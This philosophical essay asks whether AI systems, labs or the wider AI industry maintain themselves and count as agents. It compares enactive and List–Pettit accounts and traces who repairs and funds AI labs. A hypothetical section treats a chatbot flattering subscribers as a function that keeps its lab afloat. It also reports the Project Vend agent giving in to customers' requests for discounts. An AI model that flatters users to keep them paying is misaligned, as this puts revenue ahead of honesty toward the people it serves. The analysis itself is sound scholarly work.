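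A self-sufficient AI population would have a loop much like the one Jaeger describes in the cell, because its software would direct the machines that make the chips it runs on. Unlike a cell's chemistry, the software could move to other hardware, but Montévil and Mossio's closure of constraints requires only that the parts maintain one another. Jaeger's standard is stricter, and an AI population could meet theirs but not his.

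His argument that an algorithm gets its goals from outside would also be somewhat weaker. The AIs' goals would have come from human training, just as many traits of maize came from human breeding. But with no engineers left to step in, a population that neglected its power plants would shut down, so its success or failure would affect whether it continued to exist. Barandiaran and Almendros found that ChatGPT's successes and failures have no such effect.

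Rubin and colleagues' case is strongest against software alone and against the systems that exist now. They write about what "current" artificial systems lack, and point to laboratory-made cells and chemical networks as a way to explore how closure might arise. Neither they nor Jaeger shows that an industry run by machines couldn't maintain itself, and the obstacles Lee describes are practical.

If such an industry existed, the rule of maximal closure would apply to it too. Its mines, factories, robots and models would depend on one another, so the closed system would be the whole population rather than any single agent or team of agents inside it.

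## Whether agency needs closure at all

A team of AI agents inside a self-sustaining industry might plan the mining and run the power plants. Under the rule of maximal closure, the team would still not be an individual and so could not be an agent. Many philosophers would take this as a reason to reject the rule. In their view, a system is an agent because it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them, regardless of who repairs it or pays for it.

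### Beliefs, goals and action

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a view of this kind for organizations in their book *Group Agency* (2011). According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they consider three conditions necessary and jointly sufficient for agency: representational states (beliefs), motivational states (desires or preferences), and the capacity to process both and act on them. Companies, trade unions, governments and churches can all qualify as agents.

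In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives an everyday example of agency. He believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes there. His conditions for agency are having beliefs and desires and acting on them, and they don't require an agent to maintain itself. A company funded by government grants can meet them as well as one funded by its sales.

An organization's decision procedure can produce views that its members don't share, so a company could have beliefs beyond those of its managers. Suppose the three directors of a lab agree to release a model only if it is safe, legal and profitable. Each director doubts a different one of these points, so each would vote against release, but two directors support each point. If the board votes on the points one by one and follows the result, it releases a model that no director would have released. If it also took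 a majority vote on the release, it would hold both that the model meets every requirement and that it should not be released. List cites formal results showing that a group often can't keep its views consistent by taking the majority opinion on each question separately. It needs some other procedure.

List argues that group agents are real because we can't do without them in explanations. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as having goals, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. If we need a property to explain how something behaves, he thinks, we have a provisional reason to believe it has that property, just as we have reason to believe in gravity. This test excludes many groups. Treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent explains nothing, and when workers strike or villagers cooperate on a common project, the agents are still the individuals.

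List thinks that AI systems can meet the same conditions. Agency can run on different "hardware", which is biological in animals, electronic in robots and social in companies. He describes group agents as a special case of AI. He compares designers to parents, who do much to shape a person, although the adult is an agent distinct from them. Similarly, he thinks an AI system above some threshold of autonomy is a new agent, however it came to exist. He allows that simpler systems may be only advanced tools.

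This account also differs from the closure test in how it treats people. For List, members make up a company and its views depend on theirs, whereas designers and operators only have a causal influence on an AI system. The engineers who repair the system are therefore outside it, even if their team and the system maintain each other. List's account also has no equivalent of the rule of maximal closure, so an AI system can be an agent inside a company that is itself an agent, just as a director can.

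An AI collective that keeps a shared plan, reads its test results and changes its code in response has states that work like beliefs and goals. Whether the collective itself is an agent, and not just its members, depends on whether something settles what the group as a whole will do. If each copy of a model picks its own task and nothing resolves conflicts between them, the copies resemble List's villagers.

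### Agency without intelligence

List's conditions require something like beliefs. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, requires less. He denies that language models think, reason or understand, but he considers them agents because they act successfully and can improve through training. A sea wave also affects the world, but it can't learn to do so more successfully. He concludes, "We have liberated agency from intelligence." *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's description of a later lecture, adds that these systems act without intention.

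Some of Floridi's evidence is out of date. In January 2023, for example, ChatGPT failed to work out the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, which current models do easily. But if agency doesn't require intelligence, models can be agents whether or not they are intelligent.

Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that Floridi's idea of an agent is too broad. By a definition Floridi gave with J. W. Sanders in 2004, an earthquake is an agent because it starts a change in its surroundings. The example doesn't apply to Floridi's 2023 article if the kind of agency described there requires learning. Van Lier would call something an agent only if it has a say in what it does, and argues that a language model and its user together form one collaborative agent, in which the user supervises. This is another whole made of a person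 and a machine, but its boundary depends on who directs the work, not on who maintains whom. The argument relied on the model's need for prompts and corrections, so it fits a chatbot better than agents that work for days on a one-line goal.

Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, comes closer to the idea of a sociotechnical whole. He describes ChatGPT as a "hugely expensive real-time engineering exercise" that firms constantly monitor and direct, rather than a free-standing system that improves itself. This answers Floridi's point about learning well, since the firm decides what counts as an improvement. It is a weaker reply to the claim that the system acts, because firms also monitor and direct their employees, who still act.

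Wong (2025) complains that writers on artificial agency, including Floridi, assume that artificial systems can act and don't ask how this is possible. Defenders of closure answer that question in a way that leads them to deny that today's systems are agents.

### Borrowed goals

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde belong to the enactive school in cognitive science, which explains mind and agency by how living things maintain themselves. Enactive writers object that List and Floridi take goals for granted. In the enactive view, a system has a goal only if it can fail by a standard of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues write that planets cannot "fail" to follow the laws of nature. A machine that doesn't maintain itself has nothing of its own at stake, so its goals are not its own, as Barandiaran and Almendros argued about ChatGPT.

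Several recent papers apply this argument to AI. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes evaluating oneself from having one's own standards, and finds neither in supervised learning, where a model is trained on examples with known answers. Coding agents now evaluate their own work by running tests, but the tests serve a goal that someone else set. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) notes that massive investment and constant human maintenance keep the hardware running, which has largely protected artificial agents from the dangers living things face. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) rejects the suggestion that a data center's energy use is a kind of metabolism, because the hardware has no interest in whether the algorithm survives.

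Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, apply the enactive test for agency to groups. They conclude that systems of many software agents fail it at both levels, because neither the group nor its members mark themselves off from their surroundings or have goals that serve their own persistence, though they don't think passing is impossible in principle. A flock of birds comes closer, because it forms and moves itself. But a simulated flock needs only three rules: avoid collisions, match your neighbors' speed and stay near the center. The birds either follow the rules or there is no flock. Stapleton and Froese think this leaves no room for the flock to do better or worse and adjust, so it has no norms. An ant colony can run short of food or get too hot, and the ants respond in ways that keep it within safe limits, so Stapleton and Froese think the colony may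 well be an agent.

List's comparison with parents doesn't fully answer this argument. Enactive writers accept that people get many of their norms from others. Barandiaran and colleagues add that a person takes on those norms, succeeds or fails by them, and is affected by the result. A daughter who adopts her parents' ambitions has a life that can go well or badly, but an AI system that adopts its designers' goals may have nothing comparable.

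It isn't obvious that a goal has to serve the survival of whoever has it. If a company's directors decide to close it within a year and carry out the plan skillfully, then on List's account the company is an agent until its last day, pursuing its own closure. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) argues that the essence of agency may not be a drive to preserve oneself above all else, at least if we understand the self narrowly. People die for causes, and ants die defending their colony. Enactive writers can reply that only a being that maintains itself could come to care about a cause, even one it dies for. But this claim about where the ability to have goals comes from needs its own argument.

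### A person on life support

Dependence on other people for repair, supplies and money can't by itself show that an AI system is not an agent. A woman in intensive care may need a ventilator to breathe, a dialysis machine to clean her blood, and nurses to feed her through a tube. Other people pay for this care, and she would soon die without it. But if she is awake, follows the news and refuses one of the treatments her doctors offer, hardly anyone would deny that she is an agent.

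Defenders of closure can accept a patient's dependence on a ventilator, because a closed system may rely on external constraints. Her cells and remaining organs still maintain one another, and if the ventilator stops, that is bad for her and not only for the hospital. Barandiaran and colleagues describe a doctor operating on a patient. The doctor acts, but the standard for success comes from the patient's own body. Enactive writers would say that when an engineer restores a crashed model, the standard comes from the engineer or the company instead.

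The case gets harder if machines replace her heart, her liver and eventually everything except her brain, and she goes on making plans and refusing treatments. The defender can point out that her brain cells still have their own metabolism, but she isn't thinking of her cells when she makes a decision. Barandiaran and colleagues also allow norms to rest on self-sustaining forms of psychological or cultural life, so her habits of thought might be enough. But then the defender has to explain why an AI collective's standing plans and working routines, which also shape one another, could never be enough.

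Now imagine that machines rebuild her brain cells as well, so that no part of her maintains any other, while her thoughts continue as before. By List's conditions she is still an agent. A strict defender of closure has to say that she stopped being one, although neither she nor her visitors could tell when. This is hard to believe, but the example is so far from anything possible that our reactions to it are weak evidence.

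The rule of maximal closure runs into trouble with a much more ordinary case. Suppose a private clinic's only patient depends on its equipment, and the clinic would close without her fees. If payment counts as a direct link, as the argument for the whole requires, then she and the clinic form a closed set and she is no longer an individual. In a large public hospital that didn't need her fees, she would still be one. But whether she is an agent surely can't depend on the clinic's finances.

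Montévil and Mossio's reply about cells doesn't help, because one cell makes a negligible difference to an animal, whereas this clinic would not survive losing her. The defender could say that her body's dense organization still makes her a distinct unit, but then a densely organized AI collective could be a unit inside a lab. The defender could also call payment indirect, but then payments would no longer join customers to a lab.

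### What the enactive side can concede

Enactive writers disagree about how strictly to define autonomy. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a strong version of the enactive view that ties autonomy to metabolism, and a softer one that allows synthetic forms of self-maintenance. It contrasts both with functionalist views, on which any system with enough control, prediction and self-regulation can be autonomous. Stapleton and Froese, in *The Enactive Philosophy of Embodiment*, argue that a genuine agent must be biologically embodied. By that standard, a collective made only of software could not be an agent, though a whole that includes people might be.

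Someone who holds the softer version can concede that an agent may need constant help, need not be alive, and may get its goals from others. She can also concede that an AI collective pursues goals in List's sense, which is enough for us to predict its behavior and take precautions against it. But she denies that anything is good or bad for the collective itself. If she is right, shutting the collective down does not harm it, though it may disappoint the people who wanted its work.

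Even this narrower claim is hard to state clearly. In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett finds a problematic ambiguity in how enactive writers define value and norms. "Good for" has two meanings in the case of the woman in intensive care. The treatment she refuses might be good for her in the sense that it keeps her body going, but bad for her in the sense that she doesn't want to live that way. Closure can explain the first sense. List's conditions come closer to the second because they include her preferences, although a preference need not involve caring.

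### Whether the whole would act

If the sociotechnical whole is closed, despite the doubts about payment, it would meet the individuality condition. To be an agent, it would also have to be the source of its actions and have norms of its own.

To be a source of actions, the whole that includes AI systems, labs, users and markets needs something outside itself to act on. Barandiaran and colleagues define a system's environment as the outside processes that can affect it and that it affects in return. If the whole is one lab with its staff and customers, its environment includes rival labs, regulators and people who don't use its products. If the whole is the entire AI industry, rival labs are part of it, but governments and other industries are still outside. Even industrial society has an environment, since it changes the climate and the climate affects it.

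There is always something to act on, and the difficulty is to find an action that belongs to the whole. Barandiaran and colleagues don't require an agent to supply the energy for what it does. A gliding bird is still acting when the wind carries it, because it steers with small movements. They require that the agent change its own relation to its environment in a way that helps to keep it going. A lab does this when it arranges a new supply of electricity before the old one runs short. If ten labs each do it separately, the industry gets more electricity too, but the labs' decisions fully explain the result.

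Some enactive writers think an industry could be an agent even though it acts only through its members. Stapleton and Froese consider an ant colony a likely agent, although it moves to a new nest only because every ant walks there. Barandiaran and colleagues deny that the regulation agency requires can come from one part that follows a fixed norm regardless of how the rest is doing. Moreno, however, requires a regulatory center, and List would look for a procedure by which the industry forms its views. An industry has neither, although a single lab has both.

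Normativity requires that something count as failure for the whole. If the whole is closed, the obvious candidate is falling apart, with contracts lapsing, data centers closing and staff finding other jobs. But by the standard Stapleton and Froese apply to flocks, the whole must also be able to do better or worse and adjust. The AI industry can run short of chips or money, and it often adjusts, because higher prices draw in more suppliers. These responses serve each company's expected profits, however, and protect the industry only when the two coincide. In an investment boom, they can lead companies to build far more than customers will ever pay for, and so cause a collapse.

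Growth by itself is not evidence that an industry has a goal. In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) argues that a state toward which a system tends is not a goal if it is only an effect of how the system works and plays no causal role in it. Bich also argues that closure alone is not enough to explain the purposes of organisms, because they don't only replace their parts but also control their own processes and behavior to suit their circumstances. By this standard, a closed industry with little control over itself would have at most a very limited kind of purpose.

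The case is better for one lab and the people around it. Stapleton and Froese suggest that founding a country creates a new individual that deals with other countries and has its own norms, and that an institution able to face its own members in court might also be one. A lab can make agreements with other companies, sue an employee and change its plans when money runs short. Stapleton and Froese are glad that countries are far from being organisms, because the more closely an institution is integrated, the less freedom it leaves its members. They cite a warning from Di Paolo on this point.

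### What a chatbot is for

Closure would matter for the AI systems inside the whole even if the whole were not an agent. On the organizational account, a part's function is what it does to help maintain the closed system that maintains it. The heart's function is to pump blood, and its sound has no function, although doctors find it useful. *A Matter of Time* contrasts such functions with a hammer's, which comes from a user or designer. An AI system inside a closed whole would have both a function in maintaining that whole and the purposes its users or designers give it, and these could conflict.

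A hypothetical lab gets all its income from one chatbot, which has a million subscribers paying $20 a month. The lab spends $17 million a month on staff and computing. The designers built the chatbot to give accurate answers, but only 700,000 subscribers stay for the answers. The other 300,000 stay because it flatters them and keeps them company. Without them, the lab's monthly income would fall from $20 million to $14 million, and it could not cover its costs. Accuracy and flattery both help to maintain the lab that maintains the chatbot, so both are functions of the chatbot, although nobody designed it to flatter.

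Some things the designers intended may have no function. Accurate answers to people who will never pay, and who bring in no one else, cost the lab money and maintain nothing. Refusing dangerous requests has a function only if it helps the lab survive, for example by preventing lawsuits or a ban. Suppose the designers make the chatbot more honest, and 200,000 subscribers leave. The change is an improvement by the designers' standard but a malfunction by the standard of the whole, because income falls to $16 million, less than the lab spends.

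The answer also depends on where the closed system ends. If the system is one lab and its customers, winning customers from a rival lab is a function of the chatbot, because it helps to maintain the lab. If the system includes both labs, winning those customers only moves money from one part to another. If the system is only the model and its agent software, the model's function is to write and repair that software, and talking to customers has no function.

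Calling flattery a function means that the lab, as it currently works, depends on the flattery. The staff can still remove it, but they would then have to cut costs or find another source of income. Calling it a function doesn't defend it or imply that the chatbot is trying to earn money.

### Both tests applied

The enactive test suits organisms best and List and Pettit's suits organizations best, though there is some dispute about these matches. Jaeger holds that the simplest organisms have internal predictive models of the world, in a very broad sense of "model". If these count as beliefs, a bacterium may pass List and Pettit's test. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist, and compares List and Pettit's account with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals come to coordinate their intentions. In the table,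 "lab" means the company and its staff but not its customers.

| System | Enactive test: closed, source of its actions, norms of its own | List and Pettit's test: beliefs, goals, action based on them |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Disputed: its chemistry may be too simple to count as beliefs and goals |
| AI collective | Disputed: its software and model may maintain each other, but people supply the hardware and most of the goals | Disputed: yes for List if a shared procedure settles what it does, no for those who think its goals are borrowed |
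| Lab | Disputed: it may be closed by itself, only together with its customers, or not at all | Disputed: yes for List, but Spiegel questions whether groups exist |
| Sociotechnical whole | Disputed: payment may be too indirect to close it, and it may only be the sum of what its members do | Probably not: it has no common procedure for forming beliefs or goals |

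## Who depends on whom

Some disputes over those verdicts are about definitions, but others are about facts, chiefly who keeps AI companies going and who would fail without them. One way to investigate the facts is to suppose that each group of people withdraws in turn, and ask what would fail, how soon, and whether the group needs AI to maintain itself. A group that doesn't need AI is an external constraint, even if its departure would do great damage.

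The answers in the table are rough estimates for late 2026, and they would differ from one company to another.

| Who withdraws | What fails | How soon | Do they depend on AI in return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Repairs to difficult code, then new models | Days or weeks for a serious fault, months for a new model | Yes for their jobs if the company sells only AI, less so at a company like Google |
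| Customers | The lab's income | From the next bill, though investors can cover the loss for a while | Weakly in most cases, more if agents maintain their software |
| Investors | New data centers | Months, while existing data centers keep running | Partly: they would lose money, but markets would probably survive |
| Chip makers | Growth, then the replacement of old chips | Growth at once, replacement over several years | Partly: AI pays for new factories, but other industries buy chips too |
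| Governments | Permission to offer a model | Almost at once | Weakly |

### Repair

AI now writes most of the new code at some leading labs. At Google, the share rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 50 percent by fall 2025 and later to 75 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers then review the code. PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science* puts Anthropic's share above 80 percent by May 2026 and reports that engineers' quarterly output rose eightfold.

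These figures show only who wrote the code, but upkeep also involves deciding what to change and checking the result. AI wrote most of the code, but Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

Montévil and Mossio's definition sets no minimum share, so in the invented company 12 changes in 100 could be enough to make the agent software H depend on the model M. That depends largely on what the changes are, since an agent does less upkeep by updating version numbers than by repairing a crashed training run.

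A stronger objection to the claim that H depends on M is that engineers wrote nearly all of this code themselves a few years ago. If they would take over as soon as the agents stopped, the software doesn't strictly need the agents. This objection gets weaker as the code grows. If Anthropic's engineers really produce eight times as much with AI as they did before, they may soon have more code than they could maintain without the agents.

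The agents' abilities are also uneven, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to OpenAI figures reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), its agents complete 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and 79 percent of checks on training runs. But they fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks that involve inference, the process of running a trained model to produce answers. The agents run on inference software, so if the engineers left, a serious fault in it could stop every agent at once, including the ones that might have repaired it.

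Agents can nevertheless work alone for long periods. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI works for weeks at a time to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model had scored 56 percent by July.

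When an AI system runs unattended for three weeks, staff still keep the power on and replace failed servers, so the run is no evidence that the system could last three weeks if everyone left.

In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues report that some observers see AI's growing part in research as evidence that full automation is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing tools. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, it reports that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

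Google DeepMind has had a partial test of what happens when engineers leave. By August 2026 it had lost prominent researchers, and its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines (Fortune, 2026). An older model was still in high demand, so the trouble was in developing the next one. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the lab then released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

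This fits the view that the engineering organization, not any particular engineer, is the constraint that maintains the model, but it is weak evidence. Fortune's sources also described a fight between the company and its staff over defense contracts, so the departures may not have caused the delays. The people who left may also have done much of the work on Gemini 4 before leaving.

### Funding

A lab that uses agents still needs money to pay for them as well as for its staff. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, which would come to $5.75 million over 250 working days.

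Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, based on scaling recent income up to a full year. Investment in the industry is much larger. *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on data centers and other capital in 2026, up from $91.4 billion in 2025. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, still expected a shortage of computing capacity throughout the year.

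The two sums aren't directly comparable, because data centers last for years and Alphabet's data centers also serve its other businesses. But customers' payments don't cover the construction. A lab that lost its customers could operate on its investors' money for a while. If investors left, the existing data centers would keep running but construction would stop.

Whether investors now depend on AI is more contested. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank of England warned in late November that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. It described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress in one area more likely to spread. It also thought share prices still looked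 high on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

The Bank's warning does not show that the capital markets, K in the invented company, belong to the closed set. Markets can survive large losses. After the dot-com crash of 2000, exchanges and banks kept channeling investment at lower prices. K would depend on AI in the required sense only if the losses destroyed some of the institutions that direct investment and nothing else could restore them. This is more plausible if financial stress spreads, but central banks exist partly to prevent that.

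Bonds tie the two sides together for longer than shares do, because someone who buys a ten-year bond needs the borrower to last ten years, while a shareholder can sell tomorrow. But the cloud companies could repay much of this debt from businesses that have little to do with AI.

Investors are also paying for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself, which doesn't exist yet. *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called it a "key part of the investment thesis". The article also raises the risk of an "AI air pocket", a period of spending without a matching return. So part of the money that keeps the labs growing depends on investors believing that models will do more to produce their successors. If they stopped believing this, the funding could shrink even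 if the models worked as well as before.

Some customers depend on AI far more than others. Most households could easily cancel a chatbot subscription, but a company whose AI agents have written most of its software may no longer employ anyone who knows the code well enough to take over.

Labs are also customers, sometimes of one another. The Decoder reports that some DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* mentions friction among staff over this. Anthropic in turn uses Google's chips. If both links were essential, the rule of maximal closure would merge the two competitors into one individual. The links probably aren't essential, because Google's engineers also have Gemini and Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon and Nvidia.

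### Whether an AI can earn its own income

An AI system that could earn money by itself would need fewer people between it and its customers. Anthropic tried this in 2025 in Project Vend, working with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. They put a Claude model nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius looked for products, ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers through Slack. People from Andon Labs did the physical work, such as restocking.

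The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave discounts to people who asked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #123*, emphasizes that Claudius failed to learn reliably from its mistakes, but he agrees with Anthropic that many of them were fixable. Anthropic blamed a lack of supporting tools and careful prompts. It also blamed the model's training as a helpful assistant, which had made it too willing to do what customers wanted.

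In a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer models ran the shop with better tools. The models had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and another agent acted as chief executive. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare, but employees could still talk the agents into bad deals.

A profitable shop would bear on closure only if its profits paid for Claudius's computing. Even then the loop would be small and sheltered, since Anthropic supplied the model, the premises and most of the customers, and people stocked the shelves. The trials are better evidence about skill than about closure. They suggest that agents may be able to take over the selling, which in the invented company would shorten the path from the customer contracts to the model.

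### Rebuilding

To outlast its current model, an AI system needs a successor, and agents now help to make one. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. According to Faisal, AI systems help researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find faults. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this loop runs on its own, and he said that people would continue to oversee it.

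Agents also control part of the computing power that goes into the next generations of Gemini, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). Even if people still set the total, an agent that distributes computing power does some of the regulating that Moreno requires of an individual. A lab's staff have done most of that regulating so far.

Weeks earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had reported that the company's AI research had not accelerated significantly from end to end, and that people remained involved although some components were becoming automated. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kavukcuoglu, since a lab can hand several steps to agents and gain little time if the remaining steps are the slow ones. But the two accounts suggest different degrees of dependence. People could probably make the next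 model alone if research goes about as fast without agents, but if agents account for much of the improvement, the next model would improve less without them.

People have handed over much less of the work on hardware. Cotra calls TSMC the bottleneck, because the Taiwanese company manufactures chips for much of the industry, even for companies like Google that design their own. Lee suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in its factories, and that people remain because somebody with very specific knowledge has to be on the night shift when a machine needs fixing. If he is right, the remaining human work is mostly repair, which is the work that matters for closure.

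A halt in chip production would take years to have its full effect. Large cloud companies typically spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, which is a rough guide to how long they expect to use them. If every chip lasted exactly five years, a company that had bought the same number each year would lose 60 percent of its chips in the three years after supplies stopped. A company that had doubled its purchases every year would lose only about 23 percent, because most of its chips would be new. Rapid growth therefore hides how much AI depends on chip makers until some years after the growth ends.

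Chip makers in turn depend on AI for some of their growth. TSMC also makes chips for phones and cars, so it would probably survive the loss of every AI order, though it might have to close factories it had built to fill them.

### Cases of removal

Governments, companies and users have taken models away from each other or brought them back, and these cases directly test some of the dependences.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1 (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). Anthropic still had its older models and survived the nineteen days without the other two.

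The episode shows that a government can stop a model's work, which is different from maintaining the model. Official permission doesn't produce or repair the weights, so M doesn't depend on it in Montévil and Mossio's sense. The contracts do depend on it, because Anthropic can't sell a model it isn't allowed to offer, and a long enough ban would have affected the training of later models through lost income. The government shows little sign of depending on the models, since it chose to do without their wider availability and could have continued to. Governments are therefore external constraints on AI companies, though unusually powerful ones.

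Customers once kept a model in service after its maker had decided to retire it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had grown attached to it, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026. For those six months, the model's behavior kept users paying and their demand kept it in service. This is one of the clearest examples of a model and its customers maintaining each other, although OpenAI decided both when to restore the model and when to remove it.

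Some retired models are kept in storage. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A stored model doesn't direct any process, so by the definitions it isn't a constraint, but it can become one again if somebody runs it.

Open-weight models can keep running without their maker, because anyone can download the weights and run them. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* reports more than 900 million downloads of its open Gemma models, though that isn't the number of copies in use, since one user may download the same files many times. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated in December that the strongest open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

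If Google closed tomorrow, the Gemma copies on other people's computers would keep working, but their users would not get the next version. A copy that nobody retrains depends only on its host machine for its upkeep, so it fails the first condition for membership of a closed set unless the host counts as a member. It is more like a tool, and an external constraint on its owner's work.

A user could change this by training a new version of an open model on data that the model itself prepared. The user's model and agent software would then form a loop like that of M and H, without the original lab. Somebody would still have to supply the computers and start the training, but that could be anyone with enough money and skill.

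The same weights can be part of one whole at a bank, part of another at a university, and part of none on the laptop of somebody who downloaded them and forgot about them. This is awkward for the view that only the whole is closed. Its defenders can reply that each copy is a separate constraint, just as two animals of one species are separate animals. The reply works, but it means we can ask only whether a particular copy of a model such as Gemma is part of a closed system, not whether the model in general is.

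### Three time scales

These cases cover periods from a few days to several years, and whether closure holds depends on the period. The table shows this for the invented company, with its engineering organization (S), customer contracts (U) and data centers (D), and again treats payment as a direct link.

| Period | What needs replacement | Who provides it | Largest closed set |
|---|---|---|---|
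| A run of days | Parts of the agent software | Agents, with engineers for hard faults | None |
| A model generation, lasting months | Also the weights, staff who leave and contracts that expire | Engineers, agents and customers | M, H, S and U |
| The life of a data center, lasting years | Also chips and other equipment | Also chip makers, builders and investors | M, H, S, U and D |

AI agents look most independent over a run of several days, but nothing renews the model in that time. Over several months, the model needs a successor, staff need their pay, and customers decide whether to keep paying. The data centers need little replacement in those months, so they support this loop of dependence from outside. Over several years, chips wear out or become obsolete, and the data centers become part of the loop because their replacement depends on the engineers.

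Each of these verdicts is correct for its own period, but only a description of all three periods, probably covering five years or more, can settle whether the company is closed.

No AI company has worked in its present way for five years. ChatGPT didn't exist at the end of 2021, and AI wrote only a quarter of Google's new code as recently as October 2024. A study of the last five years would combine a period when people did nearly all the repairs with one when agents did many of them. Organisms also change as they develop, but a mammal doesn't change how it makes proteins halfway through its life. So claims that an AI company, or a loop of AI systems inside it, is closed are partly forecasts that the current arrangement will last. That arrangement will end if Cotra's forecast of self-sufficient AI is right.

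### The maintenance closure test

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a test he calls maintenance closure. It is part of a scale of AI autonomy that runs from fixed automation to full artificial general intelligence. Testers measure how well a system performs, then change its surroundings in a controlled way, for example by updating the software libraries it relies on or altering the interfaces it uses. No human may patch the system during the test. It passes if it keeps at least a set share of its original score for a set number of days, by default 80 percent for seven days.

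The test has an advantage over counting how much code AI writes because it measures what happens without engineers instead of estimating it. The controlled changes also make it a harder test than leaving an agent alone. Chojecki pairs it with a test of expansion closure, in which the system must find and install a new kind of tool by itself and improve as a result. The improvement must then disappear when testers remove the tool.

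But a system can pass without maintaining anything if its software is sturdy enough that the changes don't break it. A test of closure would have to damage a part that the system relies on, as *A Matter of Time* recommends for living systems, and check whether the system restored it.

The way Chojecki combines scores also makes 80 percent less demanding than it sounds. The score is a weighted geometric mean of several abilities, including planning, memory and the use of tools. For agents that are only software, the weights add up to 10.25, and tool use has a weight of 1.25. If tool use alone declined, the overall score would stay above 80 percent until the tool score had fallen to about 16 percent of its starting value:

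```
0.8 ^ (10.25 / 1.25) = 0.8 ^ 8.2 ≈ 0.16
```

A system could therefore pass the closure test even if its tool score fell from 0.90 to 0.15 over the week. In practice, an agent that couldn't use its tools would probably do worse on other measures too, and Chojecki's scale sets a separate minimum for tool use that should catch so steep a fall.

The "zero human patches" requirement also excludes only one kind of help, since people can still supply the electricity, computers and money throughout the test. A closed system can rely on such help, but passing the test is no evidence that the system does anything to maintain the people who provide it. Chojecki's experiments are synthetic, so they don't show whether any real AI system would pass even this version of the test.

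Another part of the same scale may be more useful here. Chojecki measures how far a system revises itself by dividing each change into proposing, implementing and validating, and by default gives each stage a third of the credit. When an engineer asks for a change, an agent writes all of it, and the engineer checks it by hand, the change counts in full toward Google's 75 percent but would get only one third on Chojecki's measure. If labs published such figures for their agent software, it would be much easier to judge how much of H the model maintains.

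The maintenance test could also come closer to closure if it ran longer and used a wider definition of a patch. To cover the slowest upkeep in the invented company, it would have to run for about five years instead of seven days and count a replacement chip from a human supplier as a patch.

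## Who is responsible if the closed unit is the whole

A record of who repairs, funds and stops an AI system can also help decide who should answer for the harm it does. Knowing whether the system is closed doesn't help much, because being closed is neither necessary nor sufficient for being responsible. Cholera bacteria and newborn babies are closed, but nobody holds them responsible for harm they cause. Courts fine companies without asking whether their parts maintain one another. People injured by a company that has stopped trading can often still sue it for as long as it legally exists, even though it may have no staff, no customers and nothing left that maintains anything.

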